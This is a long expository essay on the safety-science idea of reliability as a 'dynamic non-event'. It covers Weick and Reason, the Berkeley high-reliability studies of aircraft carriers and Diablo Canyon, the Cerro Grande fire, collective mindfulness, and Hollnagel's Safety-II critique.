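# Reliability as a Dynamic Non-Event: Why Working Safety Looks Like Nothing Happening

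## What "dynamic non-event" means and where the phrase comes from

A dynamic non-event is a stable, uneventful outcome that results from continuous adjustment. The phrase is a term in safety science, the study of why accidents happen and how to prevent them. Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, introduced it in 1987 to describe reliability in hazardous work such as air traffic control.

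Driving is an everyday example. If the driver of an ordinary car lets go of the wheel on a straight motorway, the car will soon leave its lane. The road slopes towards the verge, gusts push from the side, and some corrections go slightly too far, so the driver keeps making small adjustments throughout the trip. A passenger who notices only the nearly straight path would say afterwards that nothing happened. That describes the outcome correctly but overlooks the constant steering that produced it.

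### Weick's 1987 argument

Weick made the argument in "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability", an article in the *California Management Review*. According to PSNet's summary, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), its premise is that organizations and their technologies had become more complex and more prone to accidents, so the people running them had to become more complex to match. Weick's remedies were mostly social: better communication, sensible delegation, praise for reliability, and storytelling. Stories teach people which errors a system can produce, and how to handle them, before they face one themselves.

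Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, a comparison of two schools of safety research, quote Weick's account of the "dynamic" half of the phrase: "problems are momentarily under control due to compensating changes in components". "Momentarily" is important because a change that compensates for one problem may not prevent the next, just as steering into a gust cancels only that gust. The glossary *Safety Culture*, which draws on a later book by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes the mechanism more technically: when one parameter of a system changes, others must change to compensate, or the outcome will not stay stable.

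Haavik and colleagues point out that "dynamic" refers to the work and "non-event" to its result. The adjustments are real events, and there may be thousands of them. Their result is that no accident occurs.

Weick held that reliability is invisible partly because people often don't know how many mistakes they could have made but didn't, so they have only a rough idea of how reliable they are, or why. A driver who gets home safely doesn't know whether there were two chances to crash on the way or forty. Similarly, Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick note in *Doing No Harm* that hospital administrators look at infection rates and length of stay but don't necessarily track when a patient doesn't fall.

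The other way concerns attention. Sutcliffe and Weick wrote in 2013, in a passage that Haavik and colleagues quote, that "because safe outcomes are constant, there is nothing to pay attention to".

These are separate problems, and the first is harder. The steering movements are visible, so the passenger could learn about them by watching the wheel or recording it with a camera. But a crash that the driver avoided by slowing down a minute earlier can't be recorded, because nobody knows that it would have happened.

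Haavik and colleagues argue that the work is invisible mostly to managers and the designers of instruments, while those who perform it "know very well what they are doing". This seems right, and it narrows Weick's second point, since the people who set budgets and write procedures are far less aware of the adjustments than the people at the controls. It doesn't affect his first point, because a skilled operator may know every adjustment she made without knowing which ones mattered.

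### Reason's explanation

Many doctors and nurses will have met the phrase through James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who explained it in the *BMJ*, the British medical journal. In *Human error* (2000), Reason contrasted two ways of thinking about mistakes. The "person approach" is to blame the nurse or surgeon who made the mistake, and to respond with discipline, retraining and more procedures. The "system approach" is to assume that people will always make mistakes, and to look for the conditions that provoke them and the defences that should have caught them.

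Most managers, Reason wrote, attribute human unreliability to unwanted variability and try to remove as much of it as they can. Organizations with very good records treat some of that variability as a safeguard, because it includes the ways people compensate for changing events. Reason uses Weick's phrase "dynamic non-event" to describe reliability. On this account, reliability is dynamic because "timely human adjustments" keep the system safe, and it is a non-event because people seldom notice good results.

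Reason's account is close to Weick's, but Reason describes adjustments by people, while Weick spoke of compensating changes in "components", which could be machines as well as people. Reason also shifted from "reliability" to "safety" within two sentences, as many later writers have done.

Reason returned to the phrase in "Individual and Collective Mindfulness", a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*. There he warned more sharply that managers who restrict people to behaviour judged safe in advance may be weakening the system's most important safeguards. The chapter includes two cases of heart surgery on newborn babies that the researcher Jane Carthey had observed.

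In one, a surgeon left a swab inside the baby's chest. The scrub nurse's count came up one short and she said so repeatedly, but the surgeon carried on. The swab was pressing on a coronary artery, which nobody noticed because a heart-lung machine was doing the heart's work. After ten minutes the nurse said she would hand over no more instruments. The surgeon had to stop and look, and found the swab, which avoided a crisis when the baby came off the machine.

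In the other case, a scan before the operation showed a rare arrangement of the arteries that the surgeon had never successfully repaired. He asked a colleague with a better record to operate instead, and the operation succeeded. Carthey wrote that the original surgeon might or might not have been successful. This is an example of Weick's first kind of invisibility, because nobody can find out whether the handover saved the child's life or made no difference.

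In a third case from the same chapter, by contrast, people trying to help contributed to a patient's death. An 18-year-old man, largely recovered from leukaemia, was due two drugs, one injected into the spine and the other (vincristine) into a vein. The hospital's protocol was to supply them in separate packages on separate days, but he often missed appointments, so someone put both in one package. A junior doctor, three days into the post and not yet supposed to be doing clinical work, agreed to supervise because nobody else was available. The vincristine was injected into the patient's spine, and he died about three weeks later. Reason calls this a "lethal convergence of benevolence".

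Packing the drugs together was an adjustment to circumstances, made out of kindness, so the claim that adjustment keeps systems safe cannot mean that every adjustment does. Reason's version is consistent with this, since he says that highly reliable organizations work hard to focus people's variability and keep everyone wary. It is still difficult to tell a good adjustment from a bad one before the outcome is known.

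### The Berkeley project

Weick's article developed alongside a research project that Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the group was worried about a series of catastrophes in which organizational processes seemed to have played a part, including the 1981 collapse of a walkway at a Hyatt Regency hotel and the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued that complex, tightly connected technologies make some accidents normal.

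The Berkeley group's project began with the observation that some systems thought to be prone to disaster were having surprisingly few disasters. As Roberts puts it, "organizations with a disposition to fail had not". The researchers picked three to study: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. After trying several names, they settled on "high-reliability organization" (HRO), meaning an organization that runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect in its conditions.

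Part of the puzzle was how such organizations learn at all. Most firms improve by trial and error, but a reactor crew cannot, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial", a line Roberts takes from La Porte and Paula Consolini. The idea of a dynamic non-event suggests that people in these organizations learn partly from the small corrections they make all day.

Roberts acknowledges limits in the early work. Most researchers in the field still start by identifying organizations that they believe are, or ought to be, highly reliable, and then look at what those organizations do. If all of them train constantly, that is weak evidence that training made them reliable, unless less reliable organizations train less. The team also studied parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations rather than a whole ship, and knew little of their history.

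To show why history matters, she tells an apocryphal story about the US Army on the eve of the Second World War. An inspecting officer noticed that whenever a gun fired, one crew member stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. High-reliability organizations probably keep some habits like this too, and an observer who sees only the present drill can easily mistake one for a cause of success.

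In 1990 Roberts proposed identifying a high-reliability organization by asking how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer is in the tens of thousands, the organization qualifies. The test is hard to apply because, as Weick said, people often do not know this number. Observers can count landings on a carrier deck, but they can only estimate how many would have ended in a crash if nobody had made an adjustment. That estimate depends on the theory it is meant to support.

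### Basic terms

Another driving example will help define the terms. A driver dozes off at night on a two-lane country road, and the car drifts across the centre line.

The car is now in a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to a loss. Whether a loss follows depends largely on things outside the car. If the car hits an oncoming lorry, that is an accident, an event that causes harm. If the lorry driver swerves and both vehicles drive on, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

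Suppose instead that the road is empty, and the driver wakes, steers back and continues home. Published definitions differ on whether this is a near miss. A supplement to the *BMJ* article *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000) lists several. Under one, somebody must have narrowly averted an accident. Another covers an error that almost happened but that someone prevented. A broader one includes any incident that could have been far more serious under different circumstances, and only this one clearly covers the empty road. The broader definition is more useful here because it includes cases in which luck prevented an accident. The narrower ones tend to select cases in which a defence held, and a collection of only those would make the defences look more reliable than they are.

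Ordinary lane-keeping is a level below all of these. A driver who is awake corrects a drift of a few centimetres long before the car nears the centre line, so there is no hazard or near miss to report. Most of what Weick called dynamic happens at this level. Even a very good reporting system will leave out nearly all of it if it begins with near misses.

People often use "safety" and "reliability" as if they meant the same thing. Safety usually means freedom from accidents or, in practice, a low enough chance of them. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel thinks this definition focuses on the wrong thing, and has proposed another under the name Safety-II. Reliability is broader. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* uses a definition from the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who describe reliability as the capacity to keep producing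 collective results of at least a certain quality. A courier who is on time every day because he drives far too fast is reliable but unsafe. A car that won't start is harmless as long as it stays in the garage, even though it is unreliable.

Weick originally used the phrase to describe reliability. In air traffic control, reliability is hard to distinguish from safety, because keeping aircraft separated is both the service and the safety goal. The difference is much clearer where an organization can deliver its product on schedule for years while a hazard goes uncorrected.

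### Where researchers part ways

People in safety science generally accept "dynamic non-event" as a description of skilled work, but they disagree about what follows from it, mainly on three questions.

An attentive driver would normally have an uneventful hour on the road, but a drowsy driver on an empty road would usually have one too. Because a non-event can come from constant adjustment, luck or the absence of any real danger, other evidence is needed to tell which of these produced an accident-free record.

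Reason observed that safety researchers know more about what causes adverse events than about how best to avoid them, just as medical researchers understand disease better than health. To address this, the Berkeley group studied organizations with outstanding records, and Hollnagel wants researchers to study everyday work wherever it goes well. Reason still thought failures were worth studying, because without detailed analysis of mishaps and near misses, people can't know where the "edge" is until they fall over it.

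Weick and Reason attribute safety to people who notice problems and compensate for them. An engineer might reply that a crash barrier down the middle of the road protects dozing and alert drivers equally, and that a system needing thousands of good corrections a day has a design flaw. Perrow was more pessimistic. He thought that in some technologies, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads faster than anyone can correct it, so neither skill nor design can prevent an accident indefinitely.

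## The high-reliability view: constant adjustment prevents accidents

Perrow's argument implied that organizations running complex, tightly connected technology would sooner or later fail badly. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that experience seemed to support this, but described a few organizations that did not fit the pattern. In their view, people in these organizations prevent accidents by constantly noticing and correcting small departures from what should be happening. Weick and others later developed that observation into a general theory. Much of the evidence comes from aircraft carriers, which the Berkeley group considered the most extreme setting it studied.

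### A launch and recovery cycle on a carrier

One senior officer compared working on an aircraft carrier to shrinking San Francisco Airport to a single short runway and rocking it from side to side. Aircraft take off and land at the same time, crews refuel them with the engines running, and live bombs lie around on a deck wet with salt water and oil. The crew are about 20 years old, and half of them had never seen an aircraft up close.

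The cycle starts the day before, when officers from many units argue, in person and by phone, over how to fit missions around training, maintenance and weapons loading. Each officer resists demands that would endanger his own unit and presses the others for as much support as he can get. A superior steps in only if they reach deadlock, which is rare.

The deck crew also has to park the aircraft, a job known as spotting. A bad arrangement can leave nothing able to move. One of the researchers tried spotting with the ship's planning model and jammed the deck so badly that freeing it would have meant pushing an aircraft over the side.

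Once flying starts, events can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. The researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations when something is wrong. Officers may criticize his judgement afterwards, but they will not punish him for a mistaken halt, and they often congratulate him publicly for a correct one. The researchers had expected a steep military hierarchy with constant orders and salutes.

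The checks are especially thorough during landings. A returning jet catches a cable stretched across the deck, and an engine below controls how hard the cable resists. If the crew sets the engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can pull the hook out of the jet, and if they set it for too light an aircraft, the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Someone has to identify the speed and weight of each incoming aircraft, and separate teams in separate compartments set four engines by hand. The control tower and the officer guiding the landing both repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening.

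A visitor watching an aircraft land would hear a lot of chatter, which the researchers could make little sense of at first. With experience they realized that veteran crew members monitor the chatter for deviations from the correct routine but otherwise hardly follow it. The veterans react almost instantly when they hear a deviation.

While the team was aboard the USS *Enterprise* in April 1987, the ship made its 250,000th arrested landing. By then, its crews had set the arresting engines about a million times, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced chiefs guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many mistakes the listeners on the *Enterprise*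 caught, which would be the best evidence that the cross-checks worked.

The crew's inexperience makes the record more surprising. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. Rochlin and colleagues give much of the credit to the chief petty officers, long-serving specialists who move between similar ships and teach the newcomers, including the officers who outrank them. All but the most junior people on board are teaching and learning at once, so the researchers saw the ship as "one gigantic school". They even credit the turnover, because newcomers question routines that a stable crew would stop noticing. This is plausible, but they did not have a carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

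In their most telling case, no disaster happened. Before a deployment, a carrier's crew trains for many weeks, handling single aircraft at first and then gradually more at a time. The Navy cut one ship's training by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish it during a demanding ocean exercise. They succeeded, although the referees had to adapt the evaluation. The researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, but anyone looking only at the outcome could conclude that the two weeks had been unnecessary.

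Their praise needs some discounting, since they were the Navy's guests, wrote for its journal and argued for protecting training time from budget cuts. The long-run trend is at least consistent with what they saw. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy counted 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year. The postwar Navy also introduced angled decks, a lens system for guiding landings and air traffic control radar, so the crews' adjustments can't account for the whole decline.

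### Air traffic control and Diablo Canyon

Air traffic controllers achieve reliability by deliberately staying far from the limit, whereas carrier crews work close to it because their ship's fighting power depends on doing so. A rule such as keeping aircraft five miles apart leaves a large safety margin, which gives a controller time to notice that two aircraft are converging and turn one of them. Controllers also tend to stay in the job, and their equipment seldom changes.

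If a rotating workforce and a stable one can both be highly reliable, neither rotation nor stability explains much by itself, which complicates the argument about turnover. Practices common to all the organizations are more likely explanations, and Roberts lists several from the early research. People trained continuously, checked one another's safety-critical decisions, and sent important information through more than one channel. In routine periods, decisions followed the hierarchy, but when the pace increased, whoever knew most about the problem made them.

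The Berkeley team spent more than 100 person-days at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California over six months from the autumn of 1989. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes refuelling there, when workers open a reactor and are more likely to be exposed to high radiation. Each worker wears a badge that records the dose, and radiation protection staff watch the work. A staff member who sees a dangerous practice is supposed to stop the refuelling until someone has solved the problem and written it up, and nobody can appeal the decision. A reactor at full power earned about $2.4 million a day, so a long stop was expensive, and one staff member admitted that calling a halt could get "pretty sticky".

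The plant's dealings with its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also surprised the team, because scholars of regulation generally expected a company to resist its inspectors, win them over or do the minimum. A senior radiation protection manager said he gave arriving inspectors a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and asked them to check whether his solutions were working. This is his own account, but La Porte and Thomas also concluded that the plant systematically set itself stricter standards than the regulator required. They warn against assuming that other nuclear plants do the same.

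An inspector at a plant with no accidents may find little that obviously needs attention. The manager's list shows the inspector which problems staff are currently keeping under control.

### The limits of trial and error

All this watching is necessary because people who learned such work by trial and error might not get a second attempt, as La Porte and Consolini argued in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*.

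Serious errors are also too rare for crews to learn much from them. A carrier's crew makes thirty to forty thousand engine settings in a deployment. At one serious error per million settings, a ship would go through roughly thirty deployments between errors, and the crew would have changed completely several times. A sailor who set the engines carelessly would probably leave the Navy before an accident revealed it.

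People in these organizations therefore learn from smaller events, or from events that happened to someone else. Sailors pass on lessons as "sea stories" when they change ships, and the officers who guide landings practise on simulators. Near misses are another source of lessons, according to chapters in the book that Roberts introduces.

Trial and error still has a place where mistakes do little harm. Rochlin and colleagues say that each new carrier crew has to learn spotting this way, since no two ships are quite alike. A jammed deck wastes time, but the crew can sort it out and try again. The gradual build-up before deployment lets crews make many of their mistakes while few aircraft are on deck.

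Earlier crews also learned some of this from serious accidents. The researchers call the Navy's written flight procedures "the book of historical errors" because the procedures mainly forbid actions known to end badly. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, the researchers predicted that its navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would probably lose lives in the process. The 1991 argument is therefore strongest as an explanation of how an organization that already works well can keep learning without a catastrophe. It leaves open whether an organization could become that reliable without having had one.

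### Why weak signals are hard to see and easy to fix

Learning from small events depends on noticing them. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) observe in *Managing the Unexpected* that a problem is hard to detect but easy to fix in its early stages, and tends to become easier to detect but harder to fix over time.

A problem is hard to detect early because it has done no damage yet and its signs usually have several harmless explanations. It is also easy to fix at that stage because it is still small and in one place. As it spreads and combines with other faults, people can no longer mistake it for ordinary variation, but they have far more to repair.

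The 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected* illustrates this with a fire. On the evening of 4 May 2000, a crew in New Mexico began a planned burn of 300 acres at Cerro Grande, to remove fuel that could feed a larger wildfire. They first burned a narrow strip around the edge as a barrier. The strip's inner edge was hard to put out, so they let it burn inwards. Around midnight the burn boss, Mike Powell, sent an exhausted ten-person crew and five other firefighters down the mountain, which left six people to hold a surprisingly active fire.

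At three in the morning, Powell asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. The dispatcher wanted to wait for a supervisor, who came in at seven. When the discussion resumed at half past seven, the dispatcher asked whether this was an escaped fire and was told that the crew was trying to prevent one. The dispatcher replied that fresh crews could go only to fires that had escaped.

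The new crew arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one that afternoon. Two days later, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. It took a thousand firefighters until 19 May to stop the fire, which caused $1 billion in damage.

As the dispatcher understood the policy, help became available only once the signal was strong, and by then twenty people were not enough. They might not have been enough at seven either. If they had been, the burn would have ended as a routine job with a somewhat larger wage bill, and nobody would have known what the extra crew had prevented.

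Weick and Sutcliffe advise responding strongly to weak signals, but they chose this case knowing how it ended. Crews on many successful burns must also have met a stubborn edge or a tired team, and treating every such sign as an emergency would be expensive. The expense can still be justified when the possible loss is large enough. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a billion-dollar fire has an expected cost of $100,000, which is probably more than twenty firefighters cost for a day. The dispatcher had no such figures at three in the morning, and people facing weak signals rarely have them.

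### Five principles of collective mindfulness

In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld set out five habits that they thought kept people alert to weak signals. They called the result collective mindfulness. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, defines it as a rich awareness of detail and the capacity to act on it. This awareness has to be collective because no single person on a carrier knows every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. Each habit counters the assumption that nothing is going on during a quiet period.

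**Preoccupation with failure** means treating any lapse as possible evidence about the health of the whole system. In quiet periods, accidents provide almost no information, so people look to small mistakes instead. They will hear about those mistakes only if it is safe to report them. In one well-known case, a sailor received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool on deck, even though his report grounded all the aircraft. The paper also cites a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, which found that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A manager who took a low error count as proof of safety would have ranked the better-led units as less safe.

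The attitude is hard to keep up. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a short summary of the five principles, quotes Reason on the difficulty of staying uneasy about something that has never happened, or that happened long ago to somebody else.

**Reluctance to simplify** guards against reassuring labels. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA managers had classed the debris that struck its wing as "almost in-family", meaning a kind of event they largely understood. Powell's complexity rating for the Cerro Grande burn was similarly misleading, because he used a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that someone had posted online by mistake, instead of the correct 1, 3 and 5. The burn therefore appeared to be low to moderate in complexity instead of moderate to high. Powell was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn.

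Staff at Diablo Canyon had a more direct remedy. According to Traficom, they reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced or worked out every way the plant could fail. A quiet year could therefore still include failures they did not recognize.

**Sensitivity to operations** means paying close attention to work as people do it. The arresting-gear crew does this when a dozen people listen for a wrong setting. Someone who can hear the corrections knows that a quiet result took work. Sensitivity to operations also depends on people speaking up, because a manager cannot respond to problems that staff are too frightened to report. At Cerro Grande, it is unclear whether the dispatcher knew, when Powell called, that most of the firefighters had gone.

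**Commitment to resilience** means preparing to contain errors and recover from them, on the assumption that people will miss something. In the 2007 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe write that the hallmark of a high-reliability organization is "not that it is error-free but that errors don't disable it". Reserves can run down while everything still looks fine. By the time help reached Cerro Grande, the remaining firefighters had worked for close to thirty hours, when the normal limit was sixteen. They had held the fire through the night, but each uneventful hour left them less able to cope with the next surprise.

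**Deference to expertise** means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper's term for this was "underspecification of structures". It helps because someone junior often notices trouble first, while everything still seems quiet to the people in charge. The clearest example is the sailor who can stop flight operations. The dispatcher who waited four hours for a supervisor deferred to rank instead.

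Too much deference can be dangerous as well. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took over at Cerro Grande on the Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe suggest, as a remote possibility, that others watched the fire less carefully because they assumed he would catch anything important. The five habits can therefore conflict, and an organization that defers to its best expert still needs other people to keep watching.

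The principles come from studies of unusually good performers. Weick and Sutcliffe acknowledge that later analyses found the three original units to be the best of their class. Studying them can show what skilled work looks like, but it leaves open whether ordinary units do much the same things and whether the practices themselves lower accident rates. Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that any such habits could be enough to prevent accidents.

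### The conditions for high reliability

The Berkeley researchers did not think attentive people were enough to sustain constant adjustment. Rochlin and colleagues argued that a carrier also needed enough time at sea, experienced chiefs and a lot of duplicated effort. Some people in the ship's combat centre, for example, were "just watching" others work, which a manager looking for savings could easily mistake for waste. The researchers concluded that safe operation at this level has a minimum cost, which the public has to be willing to pay. They also doubted that the Navy would always ask for what it needed, because its "can-do" culture made officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

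The other main condition is pressure from outside. Roberts reproduces six criteria that Rochlin proposed in 1993 for calling an organization highly reliable, and several concern the outside world. The organization must stay safe to be allowed to operate, but it must also deliver the service that the public expects, so it cannot stay safe by cutting service. If safety or service slips, outsiders notice and complain almost immediately. Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, writing in the same book as Roberts, describe public dread and regulation as critical influences that researchers have studied too little.

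The Diablo Canyon manager who volunteered his worst problems also knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine the plant heavily or shut it down. His candour may have come from the plant's culture, from fear of the regulator or from both, and a study of one plant cannot separate these causes.

Weick and Sutcliffe are optimistic that other organizations can adopt the five principles. In the 2007 edition, they argue that high-reliability organizations differ less from the rest than it seems, because trouble starts small everywhere. This is a good reason to think the habits would be useful elsewhere, but a weaker reason to expect them to last in a company with no strong regulator and customers who would not notice if its safety margins shrank.

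## The Safety-II view: learn from what goes right

Hollnagel agrees with Weick that people keep hazardous systems safe by constantly adjusting, but he objects to calling the result a non-event. A flight that lands safely is an event that researchers can observe. He thinks safety managers rarely observe such flights because they define safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, a view he calls Safety-I. Under his alternative, Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right under varying conditions.

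Hollnagel made the case in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper he wrote with three air traffic safety specialists for EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates European air traffic. He made it again the following year in a book, *Safety-I and Safety-II*. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) then published a version for health care under the white paper's title.

### One failure in 10,000

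Suppose an operation fails once in every 10,000 attempts. Regulators demand a detailed report on the failure, investigators look for its causes, and managers remove those causes or add barriers. The white paper calls this "find and fix". The other 9,999 attempts produce no report, and few people have a method, or even much vocabulary, for describing them.

In commercial aviation the imbalance is far greater. In 2012 airlines flew about 37.5 million flights and had 75 accidents, 15 of them fatal. That is one accident in 500,000 flights, so an analyst who reads only accident reports learns nothing directly about the other 99.9998 per cent of flights.

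Analysts often say that people are responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of failures. In an early version of the argument, Hollnagel (2010) asked whether people are also responsible for 80 to 90 per cent of successes. An analyst who credits the machinery and procedures when things go well, and blames people when they don't, will naturally want to limit what people can do.

Successes are worth studying because nobody can interpret a failure without knowing what normally happens. Hollnagel sometimes argues from the numbers alone, as if 9,999 successes must be a better basis for learning than one failure. That argument is weaker, because 9,999 nearly identical successes might teach very little.

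In a hospital example from *Health Care*, Hollnagel (2017) reports that about one blood sample in 2,000 is in a tube labelled for the wrong patient. Investigators had listed the main causes, such as labelling tubes away from the bedside, and made 40 recommendations. Hollnagel complains that in this kind of work, safety managers know the number of failures (the numerator) but seldom the number of times the same work went well (the denominator).

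Some invented figures show how much the denominator matters. Suppose a hospital takes 200,000 samples and mislabels 100, 60 of which nurses labelled away from the bedside. If nurses label 60 per cent of all samples that way, the practice makes no difference to the error rate. If they label only 5 per cent that way, the error rate is about 1 in 170 away from the bedside and 1 in 4,750 beside it, and the hospital should stop the practice at once. An investigation of the 100 errors would produce the same findings in both cases.

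The calculation requires both failures and successes. It supports Hollnagel's complaint that safety managers neglect ordinary work, but it does not justify neglecting accidents.

### Measurement and money

If accidents are the measure of safety, a perfectly safe organization has nothing to measure. Its managers can't show that their efforts worked, so they will struggle to argue for more money. The European Union's air traffic modernization programme aimed to improve safety tenfold, and the white paper questioned how counting fewer accidents could measure that. A region with two serious accidents a year would need to see a fall to one every five years, and most budgets come up for review sooner than that.

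They compare safety spending to insurance. Managers know what it costs, but they don't know what it has spared them, and they can't prove that a precaution is the reason an accident didn't happen. This biases the calculation towards cutting, particularly in hard times. The white paper sets out how managers would judge each combination of spending and outcome under the two definitions:

| View and decision | No accident follows | An accident follows |
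|---|---|---|
| Safety-I, money spent | Unnecessary cost | Justified investment |
| Safety-I, money saved | Justified saving | Bad luck or bad judgement |
| Safety-II, money spent | Everyday work improves anyway | Justified investment |
| Safety-II, money saved | Work may stay acceptable but doesn't improve | Bad judgement |

Under Safety-I, safety spending looks worthwhile only if an accident happens anyway. Safety-II avoids this problem because the spending is meant to improve ordinary work, whether or not an accident would otherwise have happened.

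That is true of some safety spending, such as better handovers between nurses, which might prevent harm and also save time. It is much less true of a lifeboat, which does nothing for an ordinary crossing. Pure protection has the same funding problem under either definition.

Even efforts that fit the Safety-II view may take a long time to show results. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel described a Swedish pilot project in which health-care staff met briefly every day to talk about their work. Asked about the return on that time, he said it would come in the longer term and nobody could measure it in the next two weeks or two months. A manager with a full emergency room might find the meetings no easier to justify than efforts whose result is that an accident didn't happen.

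### From non-event to event

Hollnagel (2014), in *Is safety a subject for science?*, questioned whether safety, as people usually define it, is a proper subject for science, because the definition describes what happens when safety is absent. He concluded that safety science should focus on situations where nothing goes wrong.

To do that, researchers need something to observe. Haavik and colleagues quote a 2014 passage in which Hollnagel called Weick's definition clever but saw a "small problem" in how to count, or even notice, something that hasn't happened. He proposed to "turn the tables" and call safety a dynamic event, so that the event is an activity that goes well and the non-event is an accident. An observer who makes the effort can count both.

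Hollnagel (2017) writes the new definition as a sum over everything an organization does:

$$\text{Safety} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{acceptable outcome})_i$$

Taken literally, this formula can give an airline a higher score when it becomes less safe. An airline that makes 100,000 flights with one accident scores 99,999. If it doubles its flights and has ten accidents, it scores 199,990, although its accident rate is five times as high. Dividing by the number of flights fixes this, but the success rate is then one minus the failure rate and adds no information. Haavik and colleagues say that Hollnagel is "essentially not doing much more than playing with words", although they think the new wording usefully directs researchers to the work itself.

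The redefinition is more useful as a reason to record how the work went. One nurse may finish a drug round with time to spare, and another may finish by skipping a check. Both outcomes are acceptable, but the second nurse came closer to harming someone. Hollnagel draws performance as a line that rises and falls over time above a limit of unacceptable performance. Counting accidents shows only when the line crosses that limit, but observing ordinary work can show some of the movement above it.

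Observation solves only part of Weick's problem, however, since it still can't count the accidents that people's adjustments prevented.

### Why success and failure look alike beforehand

People walking through a crowd seldom collide, because each keeps adjusting to what the others are doing or seem about to do. Hollnagel uses this example to introduce performance variability, the everyday differences in how people do a task as they adapt to conditions. Staff rarely have all the time, equipment and information a task needs, so they make do. Their adjustments are approximate and usually good enough, but occasionally several combine badly and someone gets hurt.

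In Hollnagel's view, success and failure come from the same source. The fatal vincristine injection that Reason described fits this view, because it began with people bending the rules to help a patient. Staff in a busy hospital probably bend rules in similar ways every week, often to patients' benefit. When investigating the accident, Hollnagel would first ask how the task usually succeeds, and then look for what was different that day. He would also expect a ban on all such rule-bending to prevent some good outcomes as well as bad ones.

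He therefore attacks two assumptions behind Safety-I. One is that an investigator can understand a system by taking it apart. The white paper illustrates this with a diagram of a car crash, whose branches lead back to heavy rain, an unmade road, worn tyres and a sleepy driver. Each is a lasting condition that somebody could find afterwards and correct. But some accidents come from a brief coincidence of conditions that no longer exist when the investigators arrive, so they have to infer the causes.

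The other assumption, which the white paper calls bimodality, is that each part either works or has failed. This describes a light bulb fairly well, but a tired controller who is a little slower than usual, and perhaps more careful in some ways and less in others, has not failed in any sense that would justify replacing her.

*Right Flight* (Darby, 2014), a review of the book, recounts Hollnagel's history of how these ideas spread. In the early industrial age the main danger was unreliable machinery, and engineers learned to check it part by part. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, specialists turned to the human operator, whom they saw as another unreliable part. Disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion then drew their attention to the organization. Hollnagel thinks a question that suits a valve may not make sense when applied to a hospital.

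He separates systems by how well people can describe them. A system is tractable if people know its principles, its description is simple, and it doesn't change while they are describing it. People only partly understand an intractable system, which changes before they can finish describing it. Nobody can write complete instructions for such a system, so the people working in it have to fill the gaps.

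Hollnagel and his co-authors concede that taking things apart works reasonably well for technology. But *Safety-I and Safety-II* (Hollnagel, 2013) gives a counterexample, the battery failures on the Boeing 787. Experts spent more than 200,000 hours investigating them without finding a root cause.

The white paper goes too far in concluding that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work. The five-mile rule constrains normal work, and it gives air traffic controllers time to adjust. In *Safety III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who favours designing hazards out, objects that Safety-I as the paper describes it was never the prevailing approach in any industry.

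### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is the task as rules and managers describe it, and work-as-done is the task as people carry it out. If the two were identical, safety would only require writing good procedures and making people follow them. Hollnagel traces this idea to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of the early twentieth century, which broke factory tasks into steps to make them more efficient. He notes that Taylor was not concerned with safety.

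In hospitals, it would be hard to make actual work match the written rules exactly. Emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies, according to research by Carthey and colleagues that Hollnagel cites. A surgical team could hardly consult them all while the patient waited.

Rules can also conflict. Hollnagel told PSNet about Australian studies of nurses who were supposed to take a computer trolley everywhere but couldn't take it into the rooms of patients who needed sterile conditions. The nurses found workarounds. A manager who saw only the rule might record each one as a violation, and insisting on the rule would make things worse. Hollnagel would study the workarounds and use them to make the nurses' job easier.

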